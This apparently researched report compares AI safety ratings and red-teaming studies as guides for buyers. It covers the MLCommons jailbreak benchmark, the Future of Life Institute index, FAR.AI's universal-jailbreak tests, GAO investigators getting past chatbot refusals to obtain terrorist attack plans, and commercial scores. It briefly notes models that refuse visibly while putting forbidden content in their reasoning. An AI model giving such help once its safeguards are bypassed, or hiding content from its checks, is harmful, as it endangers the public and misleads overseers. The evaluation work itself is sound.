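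In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published in October 2026, Maple, Yucel and colleagues tested eight named open-weight models on 264 requests and reported results for 11 attacks. Unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without attacks to 18.65% with them, a gap of 7.57 points. The researchers warn against reading this gap as progress since version 0.5, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed.

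The new results look much less like a uniform fall. The three smaller models, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall average was 7.57, so the average for the five larger models must have been close to zero. Three of these, Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of 3.3 points, which could easily be noise, since a rate of 11% measured on 264 requests has a margin of error of nearly four points either way.

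Maple and colleagues offer several explanations for the negative gaps. The models may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, they may have failed to understand the reworked requests, or the judge may have failed to understand the answers. Only the first would be good news for a buyer, and the data don't yet show which explanations apply. The contrast between small and large models is also uncertain, because MLCommons had tuned its attacks on three models, two of them small, and one of those small models was also among the eight it tested.

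Results by hazard changed a great deal between the releases, as these five categories show.

| Unsafe answers | v0.5, plain | v0.5, attacked | v1.0, plain | v1.0, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 24.82% | 44.15% | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 20.10% | 43.62% | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Hate | 11.10% | 36.81% | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 14.85% | 36.19% | 17.71% | 20.60% |
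| Sexual content | 40.72% | 47.13% | 20.31% | 17.67% |
| All hazards | 20.11% | 39.93% | 11.08% | 18.65% |

On plain requests, hate was the safest category in version 0.5 and one of the worst in version 1.0, while violent crimes went from one of the worst to the safest. The rank correlation between the two versions' plain-request results is −0.22 across the 11 hazards they share. Within version 1.0, the correlation between plain and attacked results is 0.48, well below the 0.87 in version 0.5. The choice of requests probably explains some of these differences. For version 1.0, MLCommons tested its practice prompts on 12 models and then favoured prompts that at least two models had failed and most had handled safely. The samples are also small. Eight models each answered 24 requests per hazard, so the 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe answers out of 192.

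The judge did not clearly improve. In a new set of 859 human-labelled answers, it missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Again, the rate of wrong flags can't apply to the main run, where the judge flagged only 18.65% of all attacked answers. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers in the new set and mostly agreed, but only one person labelled each of the rest. Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough for relative grades but advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise. They now describe safety and jailbreak resistance as "related but separate", which fits the earlier results better than calling them independent.

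Eight models are too few to settle the question of order, because a sample that small has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it is about 0.85 or higher. Version 1.0 also leaves out closed models, partly because providers' terms may forbid adversarial testing and partly because MLCommons wants to keep its prompts private. A hospital choosing between Claude and GPT would therefore find no AILuminate jailbreak grade for either. Version 1.0 also drops the specialised-advice category, so it has no jailbreak results on medical advice.

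Both releases use only known attacks, and version 1.0 allows each attack only one message, which limits what even the grade under attack can predict. Conley and Chang tested 15 models, and for eight of them the attack success rate differed by more than 15 points between single messages and longer conversations. The rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from 18% with single messages to 73% in conversations, while the rate for Amazon's Nova Lite was about 35 points lower in conversations.

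Version 1.0 names its models, so readers can also compare its results with those of other red teams. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports FAR.AI's May 2026 tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three models with a negative gap. Low-skill attackers succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor still worked without changes.

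These results don't necessarily contradict each other. The two teams used different requests and judges, and MLCommons averages over its attacks, whereas a real attacker can keep using the one that works. A model that always gave unsafe answers under one of 11 attacks and never under the other ten would have an unsafe rate of 9%. If it also gave unsafe answers to 11% of plain requests, its resilience gap would be negative.

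## Company grades set against red-teaming results

AILuminate has no jailbreak grades for closed models such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, but buyers can look up a grade for the company behind each model. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades nine companies, and in July 2026 FAR.AI red-teamed flagship models from four of them. Comparing these results is a stricter test of prediction than comparing AILuminate's two grades, because separate organisations produced them from different evidence and the Institute finished collecting its evidence before FAR.AI ran its tests.

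### How the Institute grades a company

The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other powerful technologies. For the Summer 2026 edition of the Index, the fourth, it chose companies mainly for the capability of their models on Arena, a public leaderboard, and included at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains:

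- Risk Assessment (6 indicators): whether the company tests for dangerous capabilities and lets outsiders test too
- Current Harms (9): safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, known incidents and military use
- Safety Frameworks (4): the quality of the company's published plan for managing severe risks
- Existential Safety (4): preparation for AI that could match or exceed human abilities
- Governance and Accountability (4): legal structure and protection for whistleblowers
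- Information Sharing (10): openness, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation

The staff gathered evidence from public documents, outside test results, news reports and a 35-question survey of the companies. On June 3, the Institute gave the evidence to seven outside experts, who each graded the companies in the domains closest to their expertise. The grading sheets had a standard for each letter, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), but the experts decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain scores with equal weight.

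A company can therefore gain as much from Information Sharing as from Current Harms. Two of the Information Sharing indicators have little to do with how a model responds to a jailbreak: whether the company answered the Institute's own survey, and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

| Company | Score | Overall grade | Current Harms grade | Answered the survey |
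|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | No |

Letter grades are rounded down from the numerical scores, so OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points and xAI missed a D- by 0.05. The numerical scores are more useful than the letters for checking how the companies rank.

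The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. If answering had nothing to do with the score, the chance of that would be 1 in 126. Possible reasons for the link are that answering earns some credit directly, that the answers give the experts more to reward, and that companies that take safety seriously are more willing to fill in a long questionnaire. The Institute acknowledges that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Z.ai, the lowest scorer among the companies that answered, beat Alibaba, the highest scorer among those that didn't, by only 0.01.

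The reliability of the scores is hard to judge because the Institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't measure how much the experts agreed. The order of the companies is fairly stable. For the seven companies in both the Summer 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, the rank correlation between scores is 0.89, and the main change was xAI's fall from fourth to sixth. But four of the experts served on both panels and many of the indicators were the same, so some of this stability may come from the same people applying the same views.

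### What FAR.AI measured

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports FAR.AI's tests from the week of July 13. The testers asked each model for help with five kinds of attack: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They tried 1,000 random combinations of widely available jailbreak techniques and 500 expert-built combinations. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests for at least one kind of attack. They also estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

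| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* notes that the dollar figures show how hard an attack is to find with FAR.AI's tools, not what anyone would pay for one. The announcement also describes the $58 jailbreak as working in every area tested, but in the technical results the $58 figure is for a jailbreak that works in at least one area. In biology, even the expert-guided attacks produced no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5.

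The ranking of the models seems reliable for this kind of attack. The 95% interval for the share of random combinations that worked is about 5% to 8% for Grok and about 1% to 3% for Gemini, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The experts' attacks gave the same ranking and tended to succeed where the random ones did, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of these two models with five areas. When Timm and colleagues estimated the cost in other ways, the amounts changed but the ranking did not.

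For Claude and GPT, the two models that didn't break, the test gives only an upper limit on how often random attacks succeed. If none of 1,000 such attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The testers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies. These are often more powerful, and a determined attacker would probably use them. They might reveal a difference between Claude and GPT, or show that one of them is much easier to break than this test suggests.

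### What four companies can show

In the Index, the four tested companies rank Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI. By cost of attack, Anthropic and OpenAI share first place, so each gets a rank of 1.5, while Google is third and xAI fourth. The differences between the two sets of ranks are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and their squares add up to 0.5. The short formula gives

rho = 1 − 6 × 0.5 / (4 × 15) = 0.95.

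The method that allows for ties also gives 0.95. This is the highest value possible when the top two models are tied.

The match is still weak evidence. Four companies with two tied for first can be ordered in 12 ways, so random costs would match the Index this well one time in 12, or about 8%. Even the best possible result therefore misses the usual 5% threshold. Without xAI, the chance of such a match rises to one in three. By the power formula used earlier, which is rough for such a small sample, a study of four companies has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if its true value is about 0.99.

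Rho is also sensitive to small changes in the results. If Gemini had been slightly easier to break than Grok, rho would have been 0.74. If stronger attacks separate Claude from GPT, rho will become either 1.0 or 0.8.

Testing a fifth company would help a lot, because a perfect match with the same tie would then come up by chance only once in 60 tries. FAR.AI's earlier test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in which low-skill attackers nearly always succeeded, fits DeepSeek's F. But that test used a different method, so it can't show whether DeepSeek belongs above or below xAI. If FAR.AI tested all nine companies in the same way, a rank correlation of about 0.70 would be enough to pass the threshold.

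The match deserves slightly more weight than the 8% suggests, because the Index seems to measure something that lasts longer than a single model. FAR.AI also tested the previous models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and found no universal jailbreak for either, while Grok 4.3 was jailbroken, as Grok 4.5 was. The Future of Life Institute had also ranked the four companies in the same order in July 2025, a year before these tests. Anthropic didn't release Claude Fable 5 until June 9, 2026, so no expert could have graded the company on that model's public record. The comparison still covers only four large developers, however, and their order may simply reflect how much each spends on safety.

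There is also a plausible reason for company grades and red-teaming results to agree. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences. A company that invests in such defences may also write a detailed safety framework and invite outside testers.

### Small gaps in score, large gaps in cost

Even if the order is right, the sizes of the gaps in the Index are a poor guide to the differences in cost.

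| Comparison | Difference in Index score | Ratio of attack costs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | 0.38 | Unknown |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 0.27 | At least about 50 |
| Google DeepMind and xAI | 1.36 | About 5 |

OpenAI and Google have the smallest difference in score but by far the largest known difference in cost. Their letter grades are the same overall, for Current Harms and for Risk Assessment. A hospital comparing them on these grades would see very little reason to pay more for either company's model.

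One explanation is that the Index grades how a company manages risk, while FAR.AI's result depends on which safeguards were running on one product in one week. The experts gave Google credit for publishing a framework, testing for dangerous capabilities and using outside testers. Google could do all this and still put weaker filters on Gemini 3.1 Pro than its competitors use. Filters can also change much faster than the Index is updated, as Gemini's seem to have done between the two BioTIER runs.

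The gap between OpenAI and Google may be different for newer models, but in November 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* still showed OpenAI ahead on resisting requests about chemical weapons.

The link between a company's grade and its product is weaker still for open-weight models. Mistral told Axios that the Index penalises open models, because the businesses that use them decide how to deploy them and which safety controls to add. A red team might therefore get very different results from two hospitals' Mistral-based assistants, though this doesn't excuse a weak model.

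### Does the Index already contain the answer?

Four of the nine indicators in Current Harms are safety benchmarks or sets of benchmarks: Stanford's HELM Safety and HELM AIR-Bench, TrustLLM, and a set from the Center for AI Safety that includes tests of resistance to misuse. If these tests resemble FAR.AI's, the grades and the red-teaming results agree partly because both measure the same behaviour.

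The four benchmarks in the Current Harms domain can't explain much of the result. If the experts gave all nine of the domain's indicators equal weight, the benchmarks would make up about 7% of the overall score (4/9 of one domain in six). Even if the experts considered nothing else in the domain, the share would be 17%. The domain can account for at most 0.05 of the 0.27 points between OpenAI and Google, because both got a C in it and a C covers a range of 0.3 points. Removing Current Harms from the average leaves the four tested companies in the same order.

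The 2025 edition had a bigger problem because its version of Current Harms included results from a red-teaming competition on Gray Swan's platform and from a security test by Cisco. Using those older grades to predict later attack results therefore partly means using old red-teaming results to predict new ones. The predictions may be accurate, but that wouldn't show that judging a company's policies improves them.

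Current Harms is the domain closest to how models behave, but its rank correlation with FAR.AI's costs across the four tested companies is 0.83, compared with 0.95 for the overall score. The difference comes entirely from the tie between OpenAI and Google, so it does not show that policy documents predict attack results better.

Across all nine companies, Current Harms and the overall score have a rank correlation of about 0.88, which is inflated because the overall score includes Current Harms. Even if the six domains were unrelated and equally spread out, each would have an ordinary correlation of about 0.41 with their average. Comparing Current Harms with the other five domains is fairer, and gives a rank correlation between about 0.71 and 0.88. We can't narrow this range because the Institute publishes only letter grades for the domains, and without Current Harms, Z.ai, Alibaba and xAI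 are too close to rank.

Meta has the clearest mismatch between overall rank and Current Harms grade. It ranks fourth overall, well ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba, but received a D- in Current Harms, while they each received a C-. Meta moved up from sixth place partly by publishing a more detailed safety framework, and its bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) cover catastrophic risks. Its record with the public is much worse. One expert called the company notorious for problems with children's safety and cited a $375 million jury finding. Alibaba has no published framework but did better on the benchmarks than the experts expected.

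The overall grade and the Current Harms grade therefore rank Meta and Alibaba in opposite orders, and neither clearly measures resistance to attack. Meta's D- reflects lawsuits and product decisions as well as benchmark results, and a company's chatbot can harm children without being jailbroken. The Institute also warns that the domain isn't a full assessment of current harm. Red-teaming the two companies' models side by side would help show which grade predicts better, but FAR.AI's July leaderboard includes neither company.

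### When every platform fails

In spring 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, covertly asked Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini for help planning terrorist attacks (GAO, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The investigators chose these four because they were the most used platforms, and randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, a mass-casualty bombing or an attack on the electrical grid.

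All four platforms produced feasible plans in less than 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards responded, for example by refusing, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO then used its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were viable. The information was not new, according to GAO, but the platforms compiled in hours what would otherwise have taken weeks or months.

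The company with the best grade in the Index and one that got an F both failed this test. This is consistent with the Index, because a rank only compares companies with each other. If every company halved its models' failure rate, or doubled it, the ranking would stay the same, so a good rank can't show that an assistant is safe enough for patient records.

The Institute intends its letter grades to be absolute. The experts grade against fixed standards, and no company got more than a C+, so the grades didn't imply that any of the four was safe enough. But the standards mostly describe practices such as publishing thresholds or commissioning audits, and no grade corresponds to a known failure rate under attack.

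GAO's results also can't be used to check the order of the companies. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each platform once and did not disclose which platform produced which plan. GAO labelled the platforms A to D at random, so there are 24 ways to match letters to names. Even if GAO had published how many hours each lettered platform took, the rank correlation with the Index could be anywhere from −1 to 1 depending on the matching, and the average over all 24 would be zero.

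Even if the platforms were named, their companies' grades could not be correlated with the main outcome, whether the platform produced a feasible plan, because all four had the same result. The time taken presumably varied, but platforms A and B were given one scenario and C and D the other, so only two pairs are comparable. GAO warns that the time could depend on the topic and the user's experience.

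Anonymous results can still influence policy for the whole industry. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, is preparing hearings on the risks. GAO had good reason to withhold details that might help an attacker, but as a result buyers can't use the findings to choose a product.

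GAO's success against Claude and ChatGPT is compatible with FAR.AI's $14,000, which is not a lower bound on the cost of getting one dangerous answer. At $100 an hour, 12 hours of an investigator's time would cost $1,200, but GAO needed only one plan from each platform, whereas FAR.AI was looking for a reusable jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the requests in an area. GAO's investigators could also change their approach after a refusal, while FAR.AI excluded attacks that adapt. GAO ran its tests about three months before FAR.AI did, and all four companies say they have since improved their models and safeguards.

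### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI published a pass-or-fail test alongside its ranking. Under its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, a developer should deploy safeguards that stop any known or easily found jailbreak of the tested kinds from reliably getting help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI set the requirement at a level that several companies already reach with publicly described defences. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 do not meet it.

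Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails certainly lacks state-of-the-art security, but that a model that passes may still be insecure, because they left out many attacks and kinds of harm. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. Such a requirement would work better for ruling products out than for approving them.

The standard depends on what competitors have already managed, so it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. GAO's results suggest that even the best safeguards available in the spring were not enough to stop a persistent investigator. The standard also doesn't directly cover patient records. FAR.AI argues that developers have put the most effort into guarding against biological weapons and cyberattacks, so a model that fails there is probably vulnerable elsewhere. That gives the hospital reason to be wary of Gemini 3.1 Pro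 and Grok 4.5, but it doesn't show that the other two would protect its patients' data. The standard also leaves out models that do harm without an attacker, as Claude Mythos 5 did in a UK AI Security Institute test that same month.

### An index built to apply pressure

The Future of Life Institute says the Index is meant to "strengthen incentives for responsible AI development" and to narrow the gap between what companies promise and what they do. It has never stated that the Index aims to predict attack results. By the Institute's stated aims, the Index is good if it gets companies to change.

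There is some evidence that the Future of Life Institute's grades influence the companies it assesses. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies. In 2025, the Institute advised Anthropic to publish its full whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic had done so by the next summer, although it may have had other reasons. However, four of the companies weakened or dropped their pledges to pause development while the Institute was grading them.

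Putting pressure on companies requires different indicators from predicting how their models will behave. The 2025 edition gave each company a list of ways to raise its score "with relatively modest effort", and many of the suggestions were to publish a document. Transparency makes a company easier to hold to account, so it makes sense for a campaigning organisation to reward it. But a company can move up the ranking by publishing these documents without making its models any harder to jailbreak. Other suggestions would improve both the company's score and its models' resistance to jailbreaks. For example, the Institute told DeepSeek to fix its "extreme jailbreak vulnerability" before its next release.

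## Single scores for AI models: how they are built and whether raters agree

A hospital buys a particular model, and several raters now give each model a single number or letter grade. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, grades models from A to F in its RiskRubric scheme. F5, a security company, publishes two scores out of 100, the Comprehensive AI Security Index (CASI) and the Agentic Resistance Score (ARS). Artificial Analysis, a testing firm that also ranks models by capability, launched a Safety Index on December 1, 2026. All three raters include attacks in their tests, so their scores should match red-teaming results more closely than company grades do, although the raters give the attacks very different weight.

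### What goes into each score

RiskRubric originally scored models on six "pillars": transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) lists more than 1,000 reliability prompts and more than 200 adversarial prompts for each model, plus a review of its documentation. By those figures, about one prompt in six was an attack, but the pillars' weights matter more to the overall score than the prompt counts. Security made up 25% of the original score, and transparency, which depends on what the developer has published, made up 15%.

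*RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) describes a second version of RiskRubric, planned for the third quarter of 2026. The new version lowers the weight of security to 20% and gives each other pillar 16%. It drops reputation, which mixed a vendor's track record with the model's behaviour, and adds "excessive agency", which covers whether an agent stays within its assigned scope. *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) bases the new scores on impact, likelihood and attack success rates, which should bring them closer to red teaming.

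RiskRubric also offers some of the evidence behind the letter grade. Reavis (2025) describes probes for leaked personal information and transcripts that show where a model ignored its restrictions. The hospital's security officer could probably learn more from these than from the grade.

CASI and ARS are based entirely on attacks. According to F5's *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard*, CASI reflects how much damage a successful attack would do, how complex the attack had to be, and the least effort needed to break the model. For ARS, automated agents attack over many steps, and F5 scores how sophisticated the attacker has to be, how long the system resists, and whether its refusals reveal useful clues. F5's explanation gives no numerical weights, so an outsider can't work out why a model got 80 rather than 90.

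The Safety Index combines four public evaluations with one that Artificial Analysis built to check whether refusals hold under common attack techniques (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). At least one of the public four, *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), is also adversarial. It contains 500 prompts that experts wrote to get past safeguards, each with its own marking guide. The Index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns. It leaves out data privacy, where the right answer depends on context, so the hospital can learn very little from a high score about how a model would handle patient records.

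| | RiskRubric | CASI and ARS | Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on attacks | Security pillar 25%, falling to 20%; some attacks in other pillars | All of it | At least two of five evaluations |
| Other inputs | Documents, consistency, privacy, track record | None | Answers to plain harmful and harmless requests |
| What the raters test | Models; version 2 adds agents and tool servers | Models, and agents under sustained attack | Closed models as sold, open-weight models without filters |
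| Who is behind it | Non-profit, with security companies running the tests | A company that sells AI red teaming | A testing firm, with model developers and security companies as partners |

There is no sign that any of the three charges developers for a grade, the issuer-pays arrangement that is common in credit ratings.

### What an average hides

Suppose a model scores 95 on five pillars and 40 on security.

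| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.8 |
| RiskRubric's original weights | 81.3 |
| RiskRubric's new weights | 84.0 |
| Lowest pillar | 40 |
| Range | 40 to 95 |

Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) reports that total scores at launch ranged from 47 to 94, with a median of 81, and suggests 75 as a possible cut-off for buyers. The model in the example would pass comfortably with the original weights and look about average. With the new weights, it would pass even if it scored zero on security, because the other five pillars would give it 76 points.

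A minimum rule would reject a model that scores too low on any one pillar, even if its average is high. A practitioner quoted by ReversingLabs suggests refusing any model that scores below a B on security or privacy, which buyers can already do because RiskRubric grades each pillar separately. Using the lowest of all six scores tends to penalize models for measurement error. If a model truly deserves 80 on every pillar, and each measurement has a typical error of five points, its lowest score will average about 74. The model might also fail because of thin documentation, which doesn't matter to an attacker. Setting minimums only for the pillars that matter to the buyer avoids most of these problems.

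Averaging has had the same effect on real models. The Future of Life Institute (2025) collected results from HELM Safety, a Stanford suite of five tests, for its earlier company grades. Grok 4 averaged 0.84 across the suite but scored only 0.40 on HarmBench, which tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. GPT-5 scored 0.98 on both. The gap of 0.58 between the two models on HarmBench shrank to 0.14 in the average because both did well on the other four tests. Grok 4 scored 0.40 even though no one tried to jailbreak it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* notes that HELM sends the requests directly, whereas the original HarmBench applies 16 attack methods to them.

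### Products against bare models

Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, with any filters the developer applies. It runs open-weight models on its own machines without safety classifiers. The aim is to imitate a motivated attacker, which is the right comparison for a government worried about weapons. Such an attacker can download an open-weight model and run it without filters, but can't remove the filters from a closed model.

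The hospital, by contrast, decides which filters its own assistant will have. Suppose a bare open-weight model answers 20% of harmful requests and a closed product answers 5%. If the hospital adds a filter that catches 90% of the open-weight model's harmful answers, its assistant will answer only 2% of harmful requests, making it safer than the closed product despite the model's worse score. The filter might also block some harmless answers, so the hospital would have to test the whole system.

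Comparing open-weight models only with each other avoids this problem, and Artificial Analysis publishes a separate chart for them. Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, took the same approach two days later. According to 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena gave 15 open-weight models 735 dangerous requests drawn from real conversations and ran each request five times in an isolated environment. The models complied in about 15% of runs on average, with individual models ranging from 3.6% to 44.2%. They complied with 28.8% of requests at least once in five runs. Unlike a composite score, these figures are failure rates, which a buyer can use directly.

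### Why harmless requests count

Artificial Analysis's Safety Index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives refusals more weight. If the index counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first. Scale Labs, which runs the FORTRESS leaderboard, pairs every adversarial prompt with a harmless one for the same reason.

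The choice of weights still matters. If refusals counted double in an ordinary average, a model that refused everything would score 67, while a model that refused half of the harmful requests and answered 98% of the harmless ones would score 66. Patients have good reasons to ask a hospital about overdoses and poisons, so the hospital should look at the two rates separately.

F5's description of CASI and ARS includes no such penalty, and some weak models score very well. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* (2026) lists Microsoft's Phi-4 with an ARS of 86 and a capability score of 4.9% in its August 2026 table. F5 Labs suggests that complicated jailbreaks often fail on small models because the models don't understand them. These models do resist such attacks, but they may also fail to understand a patient's complicated question.

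### Do the raters agree?

There isn't yet enough data to compute agreement among these three products. The Safety Index published its first scores on December 1, 2026, and F5's August tables are too old to compare with them because some models change so much within weeks. Hugging Face's summary of RiskRubric's launch describes the spread of scores but doesn't give each model's grade.

Four models allow a rough comparison between CASI and two Stanford suites in autumn 2025. The Future of Life Institute (2025) also collected results from the second suite, AIR-Bench.

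| Model | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | CASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 80.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 95.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 72.6 |
| Grok 4 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 76.1 (October) |

The two Stanford suites rank the four models identically, and they put the same two models on top as CASI does. Each suite's rank correlation with CASI is 0.6. It would be 0.8 if Grok 4 had fallen below DeepSeek R1 by November, which is possible because Grok 4 had left F5's top ten by then. Four models are too few for any of this to be strong evidence. Grok 4 scores 0.84 on one Stanford suite and 0.40 on the other, so the score levels clearly don't match even where the rankings do.

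F5's ranking appears to agree much less with another single score, Superagent's *Safety Benchmark for AI*, which averages resistance to attack, protection of sensitive data and factual accuracy. Six models in Superagent's top ten, from around November 2025, also appear in F5's top tens for October or November. The rank correlation between the two is about 0.03. Superagent put GPT-5 first of the six and Claude 3.7 Sonnet last, while F5 put Claude 3.7 Sonnet above GPT-5.

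A hospital choosing among well-rated models could therefore get a different answer from each rater. Raters of companies' environmental and social records have a similar problem. The disagreement doesn't show that either score is worthless, though. Only a third of Superagent's score directly concerns attacks, and top tens leave out the weakest models, which raters are most likely to agree about. Superagent's scores for the six models also run only from 78 to 83, so tiny differences decide their order.

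F5's two scores don't always agree with each other either. These are the rank correlations between CASI and ARS for models in both top tens:

| Month in 2026 | Shared models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| May | 8 | 0.57 |
| June | 8 | 0.79 |
| July | 7 | 0.96 |
| August | 4 | 0.00 |

Some disagreement is reasonable, because the scores cover different kinds of attack. F5's *The authority trap* (2026) cites Qwen3.5-4B, a small Alibaba model that scored 91 on ARS and 58 on CASI, and advises readers to treat the two scores as separate signals.

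Raters can disagree about whether a model is improving. Between early June and early July 2026, GPT-5.5's CASI score rose from 65 to 78. Over roughly the same weeks, as described earlier, GPT-5.5 began refusing fewer of BioTIER's dangerous biology prompts. Both results could be right, since the tests cover different behaviour, but together they don't show that GPT-5.5 became safer overall.

### The same score in different months

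F5 adds more than 10,000 attack prompts to its test every month. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it also changes what a given score means from month to month.

| CASI, 2026 | May | June | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.3 | 93.6 | 92.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 92.4 | 77.6 | 81.1 | 93.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 87.1 | 82.9 | 82.7 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 91.5 | 74.7 | 76.1 | 91.7 |

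All four models' scores fell in June and had recovered by August. Alibaba releases the weights of Qwen3.5-397B, so the attacks probably got harder and then easier while that model stayed the same. A hospital that required a CASI score of at least 90 would have accepted GPT-5.4 Nano in May, rejected it in June and July, and accepted it again in August.

Models' CASI rankings are usually steadier from month to month than their scores. For models in the top ten in both months, the rank correlation was 0.54 between May and June, then 0.94 for each of the next two pairs of months. CASI therefore seems better at discrimination than at calibration, at least within F5's own tests.

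By contrast, Phi-4's ARS score was exactly 87.34 in all twelve monthly tables from July 2025 to June 2026. F5 surely carried the figure forward, since fresh attacks would be unlikely to give the same result to two decimal places every time. In the CASI archive, every score in the February 2026 table matches April's, which looks like a copying mistake. Anyone who uses these tables to test F5's predictions would need to check when F5 ran each test.

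### Nobody has checked the scores against later attacks

None of the three raters appears to have published a comparison of its scores with later attacks or incidents, so a buyer has to assume that a model that does well against the rater's attacks will also do well against other people's.

The closest thing to an outside check covers only one model, Claude Fable 5. It withstood the attack in FAR.AI's July test (described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*) and ranked first in F5's August CASI table, with a score of 98. But the test came before the score, so it doesn't show whether the score predicts later results. None of the other three models FAR.AI tested is in F5's August top ten, and one shared model isn't enough to show whether the two rankings agree.

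Automated tests may miss some failures. Ubicloud, a cloud company, compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weight models and found that the latter sometimes refused in the visible answer while putting the forbidden content in their reasoning. A standard benchmark scores only the visible answer, so it passes these responses. The gap between Claude and the open-weight models was larger under attacks that adapted to the model.

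Raters could base their weights on outcomes. SecurityScorecard, which grades companies' computer security, weights each type of problem by its relative risk of leading to a breach. For AI models, researchers could start with F5's archive, which holds dated tables for sixteen months, and compare the tables with later attack results. They would also need the scores of every tested model, because the tables mostly list only the top ten.

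### What the scores are good for

Single scores take little enough work to produce that raters can cover the market. RiskRubric started with more than 40 models, and the Safety Index leaderboard has 56. FAR.AI's July leaderboard, which used a more demanding method, had four. With an automated test, raters can also run the same test on every model and repeat it as soon as a developer changes one.

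Large gaps between scores are probably informative even if small ones aren't. In March 2026, GLM-5, an inexpensive model from Z.ai, came second on F5's capability measure but had a CASI of 38, compared with 97 for Claude Opus 4.6. A hospital drawn to GLM-5 by its price and ability would want to know about that 59-point gap early on, but it could ignore a gap of five points.

### Raters that sell defences

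F5 sells the red-teaming tools it uses for its leaderboards and offers them to readers at the end of its introduction to CASI. CalypsoAI, which created the two scores before F5 bought it, ends its *LLM Evaluation* (2025) by inviting readers to arrange a call about its platform. Noma Security, which automated RiskRubric's original tests, also sells AI security. So do several of the partners Artificial Analysis lists, including Cisco, CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer. The list also includes NVIDIA and Microsoft, which make models, and Scale, which built FORTRESS.

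These companies know a lot about attacks, and it would be hard to run such tests without people like them. But they sell protection, so they gain if buyers think that models are unsafe, whereas a rater whose customers are the companies it rates has a reason to be generous. Being equally harsh on every model would make the scores too low without changing the models' order. A company could also favour attacks that its own product blocks, which could change the order without anyone noticing. There is no evidence that F5 does this, and its scores in the high 90s for Claude models don't look like an attempt to frighten customers.

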